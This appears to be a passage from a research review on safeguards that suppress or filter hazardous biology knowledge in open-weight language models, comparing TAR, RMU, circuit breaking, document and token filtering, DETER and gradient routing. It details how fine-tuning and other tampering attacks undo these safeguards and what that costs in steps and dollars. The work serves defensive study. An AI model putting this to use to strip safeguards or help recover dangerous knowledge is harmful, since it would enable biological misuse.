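The part weighted by λ_retain protects everything else:

L_retain = E_x[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G(x)‖²].

L_LM is the next-token prediction loss used in pretraining, computed on a retain text x. The squared distance keeps the activations close to h_G, the activations of the model that already has the ordinary safeguard. The two λ values set the weights of resistance and preservation, and for biology the team weighted resistance four times as heavily.

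Calculating the exact adjustment to θ would require tracing each original weight's effect on the copy back through all 64 steps of tampering. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, a(θ) = θ + δ, and applies the correction it calculates for the copy directly to the original.

The choice of L_TR was important. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's training error. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, that hindered only the start of a simulated attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. When they used entropy as L_TR instead, the safeguard eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

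TAR takes much more compute than RMU. Even with one simulated attack per round, 750 rounds of 64 steps come to 48,000 steps, although the team describes a way to sample attacks more efficiently.

In the team's own tests on Llama 3 8B, TAR lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Across 26 different attacks, most of them with 500 steps, the score after the attack averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. But TAR also lowered the score on MMLU questions from other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. The strong pretraining filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the MMLU score by only 1.7 points, though that model was weaker, so its score had less room to fall.

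### From thousands of steps to a few hundred

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, tested the TAR team's published models by repeating three of the team's attacks five times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The team's reported scores fell within the range they observed. But for each attack, the most successful of the five runs raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio above 60%, near its level before the safeguard.

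Qi and colleagues also found a 1,000-step attack that largely restored the score every time, so an attacker does not need five runs, which would total the 5,000 steps that TAR was supposed to withstand. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

The TAR team's summary of its results made the safeguard look stronger than it was. The team reported the average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of the same approach, and one of the 28 had already largely undone the safeguard. Under the definition of R, that one attack determines the result, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

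Che and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B and easily undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The table gives their results as percentages, except for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10. The MMLU and MT-Bench scores were measured before any attack.

| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio before attack | After strongest prompt attack | After strongest tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench |
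|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

TAR held out best against tampering, but its MT-Bench score shows that the model could barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues combine both effects in an unlearning score,

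S = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] / (W₀ − 0.25),

where W is the WMDP-Bio score and U a weighted average of three usefulness tests, with MT-Bench counting for half. The subscript 0 marks the model without a safeguard. A perfect result is 1. Circuit breaking lowered W by 0.44 and U by only 0.01, which gives 0.96. TAR lowered W by 0.42 but U by 0.38, which gives 0.09. These scores describe the models before tampering, so the method that looked best on paper was also among those that lost the most afterwards.

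TAR also performs poorly on a measure that covers the whole attack. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) multiply safety by capability at regular intervals during 500 steps of tampering and add up the results. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. TAR scored about 0.15, the lowest of eleven models. Latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and circuit breaking 0.297, while a similar Llama model without any such safeguard scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so the small differences mean little, but it is notable that two of the hardened models scored about the same as an ordinary one.

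*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review of the record, reports that developers of tamper-resistant methods often say their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that in tests by other researchers the best methods lasted only several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than these numbers suggest, because a step can include many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take only about 310 steps. However, TAR's original claim was in steps, so the difference in units does not explain its gap.

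These tests are not fully independent. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the review and Che and colleagues' comparison, and helped develop latent adversarial training. But Qi and colleagues separately reached much the same conclusion, and Dan Hendrycks, one of the TAR paper's two senior authors, also co-wrote the review.

Newer tests have produced similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) got all 21 open-weight models they tested, including hardened ones, to comply with harmful requests. They measured whether models still refused, so their result does not show how well a model resists tampering if it never learned the harmful knowledge.

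*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of a safeguard, because people who run a model themselves have other ways around the safeguard that can take far fewer resources. Many published values of R_A leave out whole classes of attack.

### Why the knowledge comes back

The leading explanation is that training after pretraining suppresses the knowledge without removing it. RMU's formula makes this plausible because it rewards the model for producing the wrong activations at one layer but doesn't require removing the facts from the weights. If the developer updates only three layers, the other layers stay the same, including any that store the facts or help the model use them. An attacker then has to restore the model's access to the facts, which takes far less training than teaching a model virology.

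The speed of recovery fits this account. For several methods, sixteen steps restored most of the lost score, even though they contain too little text to teach a broad field from scratch.

Qi and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They reason that if a model has lost some knowledge, further training on data without that knowledge cannot restore it. In their experiments, TAR's score largely recovered after such training. They also found that the first published TAR model scored above 45% on WMDP-Bio when they changed how they asked the questions and read the answers, without changing the weights. The second version fixed this weakness but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. A university group could therefore end up with a model that works poorly for its students and still lets a determined attacker recover the knowledge.

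The explanation agrees with Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper over capabilities that remain. It may be incomplete, because RMU's score recovered to only 57% in Che and colleagues' tests, compared with 70% originally. Some knowledge may have been lost, or a better attack might have recovered the rest.

Nobody has shown that lasting removal of knowledge after pretraining is impossible. Casper and colleagues suggest running removal methods for much longer, using them during pretraining, or training against a wider range of attacks. They also propose studying models that never learned a subject to see what ignorance looks like inside a model. But they say that training after pretraining may have fundamental limits. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which never saw most of the proxy knowledge, withstood tampering far better.

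### What a small developer still gains

These methods remain attractive because many small developers have no other way to change what a model outputs. Each training run in *Deep Ignorance* cost roughly $39,000, and the resulting models were still well behind others of their size, so a small developer that wants a competitive model has to start from someone else's weights.

The methods do offer some protection against prompting. In Che and colleagues' tests, the strongest prompt attack raised the circuit-breaking model's score by just 2 points, to 28%. A user who downloads such a model and only asks it questions would get little of the suppressed biology knowledge from it. That includes the lone novice whom RAND's Steph Guerra hopes model safeguards can stop, unless this person modifies the model or finds a copy that someone else has modified.

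The second possibility is harder to prevent. An attacker pays for the recovery once and can then upload the result, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear whether finding suitable training data would be a serious obstacle. The methods tested so far therefore add only a small expense for a willing attacker, and premise 3 fails for those methods.

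A developer who uses one of these methods can at least report exactly which attacks the model withstood, at what budget, and how much usefulness it lost. Even large companies rarely do this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Developers can also combine the two approaches by adding circuit breaking to a filtered base model, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

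## How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

Safeguards added after pretraining mostly suppress knowledge that remains in the weights, so an attacker can usually recover it within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering should make the attacker's job harder, because a model trained on almost no text about a subject has little knowledge of it to recover. The attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing time.

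### The 10,000-step test

*Deep Ignorance* compared its filtered models with the unfiltered model and copies of the unfiltered model with circuit breaking. It fine-tuned them all on expert-labelled text about the proxy topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The circuit-breaking copies soon scored as high as the unfiltered model. The filtered models improved more slowly and still scored lower at the end. The paper concludes that filtering resists tampering more than ten times as well as the post-training safeguards it tested.

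The comparison leaves out TAR, the method that trains a model against simulated tampering. The team skipped it because its training takes a lot of compute and is hard to get right, and because in earlier tests it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities.

Counting in steps also exaggerates how much larger the test was than earlier attacks. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies that the team lists ran for 3,000 steps, but some attacks with fewer steps processed far more text per step. The largest earlier attacks processed up to 64,000 passages of text, while the new test processed 160,000, at least 2.5 times as many.

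*Deep Ignorance* shows the filtered models' scores only as curves, without final values, so it is harder to say how far they rose. Before the attack, these models scored 8 to 12 percentage points below the unfiltered one, depending on the filter and the test. Afterward, they were "still well below the no-filtering baseline", according to Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors. EleutherAI, in its post about the study, calls them noticeably worse than the baseline model.

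In both accounts, "baseline" could mean either the original unfiltered model or the unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning, which also raised its score. The difference matters because an attacker who only wants to recover what the filter removed can stop fine-tuning once the filtered model matches the original unfiltered one.

The team also fine-tuned the models in the same way on harmless general text. The filtered models' proxy scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Qi and colleagues had seen the same weakness in TAR. Circuit breaking, like TAR, seems to hide knowledge the model still has, whereas filtering keeps the model from learning most of it.

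The result also means that ordinary users, such as a hospital fine-tuning a filtered model on its discharge letters, probably won't undo the filter by accident. Letters from an infectious-disease ward would be a harder case, which the team did not test.

Some kinds of behavior are easier to restore after filtering. The team also attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart. Producing such text requires no special facts, so an attacker has little to teach the model.

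Restoring knowledge of biology takes more fine-tuning. The strong filter deleted about 42 billion tokens from the pretraining data, if the deleted documents were of average length. The attack trained the models on less than 1% of that amount, although its text was much more relevant than the average deleted document. The small amount of text may be why the filtered models improved without catching up.

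A better attack might have worked sooner. The curves show the average of four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the most successful one. In a related experiment, a small change to the procedure made the team's attack slightly more effective. Tampering with the model's activations instead of its weights was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. The team suspects this tampering taught the model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

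In another respect, the test was harder on the filter than a real attack might be, because the team taught the model almost exactly what the exam covered. The fine-tuning text came from the same body of papers as the exam questions. Someone with less suitable text would probably need more of it.

### From steps to dollars

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, convert this budget into money. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the original study, and one at SecureBio, which published BioTIER. The *Deep Ignorance* team reported that its attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, which are H100s with more memory. Maiwald and colleagues take this to mean all four runs together:

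17 × 2 / 4 = 8.5 H200-hours per run.

They allow about 10 hours for the more demanding type of run, which costs $50 at $5 per hour. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, but add that suitable data may not be available and some attackers may lack the skill.

The reported time could also mean 17 hours for each run. One run would then take 34 H200-hours and cost $170. The formula that the *Deep Ignorance* team used for its pretraining compute offers a rough check:

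8.32 × 6.86 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

This would take one of the team's processors about 8.7 hours at the speed they reached in pretraining, which fits the lower estimate. Fine-tuning on two processors may well be less efficient, so the higher estimate is still possible.

"Reverse" is probably too strong a word for the partial recovery that the $50 buys. The filtered models had still not caught up with the baseline after 10,000 steps, although Maiwald and colleagues treat that as enough to recover the lost performance. The test does not show what the rest of the recovery would cost. Ten times as much fine-tuning would cost $500 on the lower estimate and $1,700 on the higher one, though the model would probably learn less from the same papers with each repetition.

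The table compares these costs for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at $5 per GPU-hour. In the first row, steps are assumed to be the same size as in the 10,000-step test.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 fine-tuning steps, enough to undo most post-training safeguards | 0.5 | $2.50 |
| 10,000 steps, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate | 10 | $50 |
| 10,000 steps, if each run took 17 hours | 34 | $170 |
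| Pretraining the model from scratch | 15,632 | about $78,000 |

The table shows why filtering can be state of the art and still cheap to undo. An attacker can undo most other safeguards for a few dollars. Undoing filtering costs twenty times that, which is still a small sum for anyone seriously planning an attack. *Deep Ignorance* similarly concedes that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. It argues that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands.

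The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining, but a safeguard could in theory make recovery almost as expensive as training an unprotected model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report some progress with a 1-billion-parameter model. When they actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, restoring it took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. If that factor carried over to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which is far from certain, the cost of the attack would rise from $50 to $1,000.

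Larger models cost more to fine-tune because the computation for each token grows with the number of parameters. Repeating the $50 run with the same text on a model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $500. But a more capable model might need less text if it learns faster or can infer some of the missing facts from the biology it already knows. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more data to recover, contrary to their expectation, though even the largest needed less than $80 of computing. It is unclear whether language models behave the same way.

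A filter that is expensive to undo today may be cheap to undo in a few years, because computing tends to get cheaper while the published weights stay the same.

### Whether good data is the real obstacle

If computing is this cheap, the protection has to come from something else, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that it may come from the difficulty of assembling data. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, so an attacker who had to assemble good fine-tuning text might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that text on real threats would probably be harder to assemble than text on the fairly harmless proxy topics.

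A simple formula shows how much depends on this. If an attacker needs n runs of h hours each at a price of p per hour, and spends D on data, the total cost is

C = n · h · p + D.

Four runs of 8.5 hours at $5 an hour cost $170 in computing. If the data costs $20,000, computing is less than 1% of the total, but an attacker who already has the data pays only for computing. The same filter can therefore be a real obstacle or a trivial one, depending on whether the attacker already has the data.

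The $200,000 overstates what an attacker would have to spend on data, because it also paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and for material outside biology. The biology papers had already appeared in journals, so the experts mainly contributed by choosing the right ones. The team's figure of tens of thousands of dollars is more plausible but still a guess. The team says that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

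Research groups that study safeguards already have such data in labelled collections of proxy papers, so for them the cost really is close to the price of computing. Developers who filter also create new collections, because the filter separates out the documents on the unwanted subject. The *Deep Ignorance* team decided not to publish the documents it had removed, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld theirs too, along with their model weights and fine-tuning code. A small developer who runs a filter should also keep the removed documents private or delete them, because attackers would no longer have to pay for data if such a collection leaked.

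The cost of proxy data is an uncertain guide to the cost of dangerous data. Dangerous data could cost more because some crucial details may be secret or exist only as unwritten practical skills. Someone would also need the expertise to notice mistakes in the text, which could mislead both the model and its user. But dangerous data could also cost less, because WMDP covers a broad field, while an attacker may care about only one narrow subject and need much less text.

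Data is also harder to collect for some kinds of model than for others. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of collecting data out of their estimates for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. Collecting data is a greater obstacle for language models, because the useful text is scattered among millions of irrelevant documents.

The filter seems to fail mainly against people who need the model's knowledge least. A person who can collect accurate text on a dangerous subject already has that text and probably understands much of it, so the fine-tuned model adds less for this person than it would for a novice. The model might still connect facts from different papers or explain them to less experienced partners.

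Skill in machine learning is probably the weaker obstacle. Fine-tuning is routine, with free software and plenty of instructions. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, can already write and fix much of the code, so a biologist who has suitable papers but has never trained a model may no longer need a partner who has. Companies can monitor the agents they host for such misuse, but not agents that run on private machines.

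Agents help less with choosing data. They can search for and sort papers, but someone still has to judge whether the text is correct and covers what matters. A novice cannot reliably check an agent's judgement, just as a novice cannot check a model's answers about virology. The data argument therefore has some force for now, but it will have less as agents get better at biology.

### Whom the filter stops

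Premise 3 holds for plain document filtering only against some attackers. EleutherAI's post about *Deep Ignorance* calls filtering tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, because the team does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The team hopes that resistance is enough against people who have little data.

The filter works well against a casual user, who downloads a model, asks it questions and perhaps tries a ready-made method for removing its refusals. Neither removing refusals nor fine-tuning on whatever text is available supplies the missing facts. Circuit breaking offers much less protection against this user, since even harmless fine-tuning undoes it.

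But a casual user can download a copy that someone else has modified. Restoring filtered knowledge takes more effort and more specialised text than removing refusals, so such copies may stay rarer, but casual users would need only one good copy. A casual user could also easily avoid the filter by choosing an unfiltered open model of similar or better quality, as long as one is available.

A skilled individual can afford the computing and handle the software, alone or with an agent, so the data matters most. An engineer without training in biology may collect a lot of text without knowing which parts are correct or useful. A trained biologist would do better, and agents provide much of the engineering skill that a biologist may lack. For a biologist with an agent, the filter turns an evening's work into a small research project. That could discourage someone who acts on impulse, but probably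 not someone patient and determined.

A funded group can afford to undo the filter. Data and experts cost tens of thousands of dollars, much less than a laboratory, and the group can pay for several attempts if the first one fails. It may also have unpublished material of its own that was never in any public corpus.

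## Token filtering, suppression and separable parameters

A filter that deletes whole documents also deletes their harmless passages, and it misses hazardous passages in documents that look harmless overall. Someone with good data can undo much of its effect for about $50 of computing. Researchers have tried to improve on it by deleting single words, training the model against the unwanted text, and steering unwanted knowledge into weights that the developer can delete before release. Like document filtering, all these methods require control over pretraining.

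### Deleting words instead of documents

In 2019, OpenAI found that its GPT-2 model had learned basic French from English web pages that contained occasional French sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, take this as a sign that models learn from fragments, which a document filter can't remove without deleting the rest of the document. Their filter therefore classifies each token separately.

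Their models were too small to reveal anything on tests of dangerous knowledge, so they used medicine as the forget domain and tried to preserve biology, its closest neighbour. During training, the developer minimises

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the simpler version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The stricter version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch." With loss masking, the model learns to predict "went to lunch" after reading about the catheter. With removal, it reads only that the nurse did something hidden and went to lunch.

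Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford started from a published tool that splits another model's activations into thousands of features, and used language models to pick out 600 that stood for medical topics. These features gave them labels for a sample of text, on which they trained a small classifier that reads the context on both sides of a token. It reached an F1 score of 0.894, where

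F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the larger model used in the *Deep Ignorance* filter, scored 0.812 on the same task. Labels for whole sentences or documents also produced token classifiers that were only slightly worse. This would help a developer whose subject has no such features to start from.

To compare the two kinds of filter, the pair trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. When both filters reduced the models' ability in medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced their ability in biology less.

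### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The study's most striking number is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000. It compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally badly:

slowdown = C / C₀(ℓ),

where C is the compute spent on training the filtered model, ℓ is that model's loss (its average prediction error) on medical text, and C₀(ℓ) is the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. Suppose a developer spends 900 GPU-hours on a filtered model, and an unfiltered model gets equally far in medicine after 30. The slowdown is 900 / 30 = 30. Document filtering achieved about that much on the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and token removal achieved the 7,000.

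Model sizes make these figures easier to picture. By a common rule, a training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter, so the compute grows with the square of the model's size. With document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was then as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with

1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters,

and with token removal it was only as good as one with

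1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters.

The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending the trend line beyond the models that were trained. The large advantage over document filtering is more reliable than the exact number.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. Token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, the method that scrambles a finished model's activations. Loss masking took 3 times as many as RMU, and document filtering 1.5 times. Token removal was therefore about 9 times as hard to undo as document filtering, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the ratio between their slowdowns of 7,000 and 30.

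### Whether a filtered model can learn to refuse

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine stayed about the same, while token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. The models also wrote free-form answers to common health questions, including one that described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Claude Sonnet 4 graded these answers and judged the token-filtered models' answers correct far less often, by a factor the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another.

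If a model's training data has been filtered to remove medical text, a developer would rather it decline health questions than invent medical facts. Earlier studies gave reason to doubt that filtered models could easily learn to do this, because models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to handle such text properly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

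The token-removal model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The loss-masking model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

The pair suggest that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is all this kind of refusal requires. Distinctions within the forget domain are harder. Their filtered models recognised medical text almost as well as the unfiltered ones, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Filtering may therefore make it harder for a university group to get its model to answer questions about flu vaccines while refusing questions about enhancing flu viruses.

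In an open model, such refusals matter mainly because they protect ordinary users from confident nonsense.

### Training against the deleted documents

Filtering removes text about a subject, such as medicine, but doesn't train the model against it, so the model can still learn some of the subject from the remaining text. Glarou and Jaggi, at EPFL in Switzerland, use part of the removed text as negative examples in a method they call DETER.

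A classifier first ranks web documents by medical content. The developer deletes the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and sets aside the most medical part of them, equal to 5% of all tokens, for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, the software takes one step on the set-aside documents. With S suppression steps in a row, the rule is

θ⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ = Update(θ⁽ˢ⁾, ∇L_F(θ⁽ˢ⁾); c · η), for s = 0, …, S − 1.

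Here θ⁽⁰⁾ stands for the weights as ordinary training left them, and θ⁽ˢ⁾ for the weights after s suppression steps. The gradient ∇L_F lists how L_F would change with each weight, and Update is one optimiser step, which adjusts the weights so that L_F falls. The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c makes the suppression step larger, five times as large in most of the experiments. The quantity to lower is

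L_F = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

averaged over the medical text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the real next token, whereas this step lowers it. Researchers call the procedure gradient ascent, because it climbs the usual loss instead of descending it.

Gradient ascent has a reputation for badly damaging a finished model's general abilities. Interleaving it with pretraining seems to avoid much of that, since ordinary training keeps repairing the damage to other abilities. Optimisers keep a running record of past gradients, and keeping separate records for the two kinds of step proved essential. In a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 points compared with an unfiltered model when the steps shared one record, but by only 0.57 when they had separate records.

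The table shows how many million tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on held-out medical papers. RMU does better here than in Rathi and Radford's comparison because Glarou and Jaggi applied it on top of document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
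| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER achieved its twentyfold advantage over document filtering at the largest size while harming biology performance less than token removal did. Loss on the correct answers to biology exam questions rose by 0.59 with DETER, 1.01 with token removal, and 0.44 with document filtering alone.

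Token removal looks weaker here than in the original study, with about twice the resistance of document filtering rather than nine times. The results don't contradict each other, because the largest model here was smaller than Rathi and Radford's and the filter had different settings. But they suggest the ninefold advantage may not hold in every set-up.

In absolute terms, DETER's 2.09 million tokens are very few. Training a model of this size on them takes about

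6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs,

or some 23 seconds on one H100 at the speed the *Deep Ignorance* team reached in pretraining. At $5 an hour, that costs about 3 cents. The better reason for interest is the trend. Between the smallest and the largest model, the number of tokens needed to undo DETER grew more than fivefold, while the number for document filtering fell slightly.

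The advantage was also smaller on medical exam questions than on medical papers. By the end of a longer attack, the DETER model did about as well on the exam questions as the token-removal model, though still worse than the model with document filtering alone. Each model came from a single pretraining run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Knowledge that a developer can cut out

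*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method of the same name that works better than filtering when some hazardous text is unlabelled. In ordinary training, the gradient from each text changes all the weights. Gradient routing blocks part of that gradient, so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes a chosen region of the model, which the developer can later delete.

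In one experiment, the team routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single number among a model's activations. After training, that number had also become associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed. The team calls this absorption. If it also works for hazardous knowledge, a developer who labels only part of the relevant text may still draw much of the knowledge in the unlabeled text into the same region of the model.

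The team then trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned about trees and forests. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the stories had labels, this method removed the subject better than filtering did.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They divide the weights into θ_forget and θ_retain and treat each text according to its label:

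- For text from the forget domain, the software sets the gradient for θ_retain to zero, so only θ_forget changes.
- For text known to be harmless, it sets θ_forget to zero while the model reads, so the model learns to manage without those weights.
- Text without a clear label changes both.

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero permanently.

They tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, θ_forget contained one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The method also made general-knowledge training about 5%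 to 6% less efficient.

A test with English and Spanish stories shows how much the method depends on labels. The team tried to remove Spanish from the model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have let all of that text through. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, equivalent to a leak of 0.7% of the unlabelled text.

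Localisation added little tamper resistance beyond what filtering provides. Restoring the model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than the 85 million needed after weak filtering. After RMU, it took 13 million. The case for localisation over filtering therefore depends on how well it handles poor labels and subjects that are hard to separate.

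### Two versions from one training run

The deletion removes the hazardous knowledge from the model, so one training run can produce two versions. The developer can keep the original on its own servers for vetted researchers and let anyone download the version without that knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer:

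h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in and h_out are the activations that enter and leave this part of the layer. E₁ is the core, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. The developer sets mᵢ to 1 to include a module and 0 to leave it out. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Filtering would need a separate training run for each.

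In an 800-million-parameter model, GRAM closely matched filtering when the team had labelled all the data. When the team had labelled only half, GRAM removed the target subjects more thoroughly. The team measured what the model retained of a removed subject by how far through training the unfiltered model reached the same level, with 1 meaning no loss. Removed subjects scored 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM.

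This separation is less strict than deleting documents. In that experiment, about half of the batches of virology text also changed the core, the part a developer would publish. The modules still seem to have absorbed most of the virology, but a developer couldn't claim that the published weights were never trained on it.

A simpler method did about as well with full labels. The developer pretrains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter on the virology data, then can publish the model and keep the adapter private. Many small developers already use such adapters, so they would probably find this easier than adopting a new architecture. The adapters interfered with one another when the team switched on several at once, and they did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. These problems may not matter to a group with only one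 subject to separate and a good filter.

A developer who only wants to publish a safe model gains little from the second, restricted version. Keeping it also means having to secure its weights, since a leak would undo the effort.

Alex Cloud co-wrote all three of these studies, so the evidence for localisation comes from overlapping teams. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which split each layer into many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for any token. OpenAI's gpt-oss and many other large open models have this design. The method moves hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

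### What larger models change

Filtering removes relatively more capability from larger text models. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern from 50 million to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model's progress in any subject mostly comes from learning general language, which it can do from other text, while a larger model goes on to learn the subject itself, which filtering prevents.

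Roland and colleagues also found that, after a small fixed amount of fine-tuning, larger filtered models remained further behind their unfiltered counterparts. But fully restoring a larger model can still take little fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the tokens needed to undo document filtering fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million as the model grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took a shrinking share of the original training compute as models grew, unlike in the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested.

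Missed documents could also become a bigger problem as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which roughly the same number of planted documents influenced small and large models. If hazardous text works the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might stop becoming more effective beyond some model size, once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

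### Why one filter fell after 0.1 million tokens and another held for 300 million

Document filtering withstood 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models were still behind after 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. The table compares these results with those of the weak filter on Wikipedia. Its last row gives the ratio of fine-tuning text to text the filter removed, assuming the removed documents were of average length.

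| | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | Medicine | Biology | Dual-use biology |
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | About 21 billion | 3.7 billion | 550 billion |
| Filter removed | 20% of tokens | 3.7% of tokens | 8.42% of documents |
| Yardstick | Loss on medical papers | Loss on Wikipedia articles | Accuracy on exam questions |
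| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.10 million | 85 million | 305 million |
| Recovered? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of removed text | 0.002% | 62% | 0.7% |

The choice of metric probably explains most of the gap. Loss is averaged over all tokens in a text, and many tokens in a medical paper carry no medical knowledge because they belong to stock phrases, abbreviations, statistics or the usual order of sections. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages, so a little fine-tuning on papers teaches the filtered model how papers are written and quickly lowers its loss. The unfiltered baseline had no such fine-tuning. The filtered model can therefore match the baseline's loss while still lacking many of the medical facts. Knowing how papers are written helps much less with an exam question about a virus.

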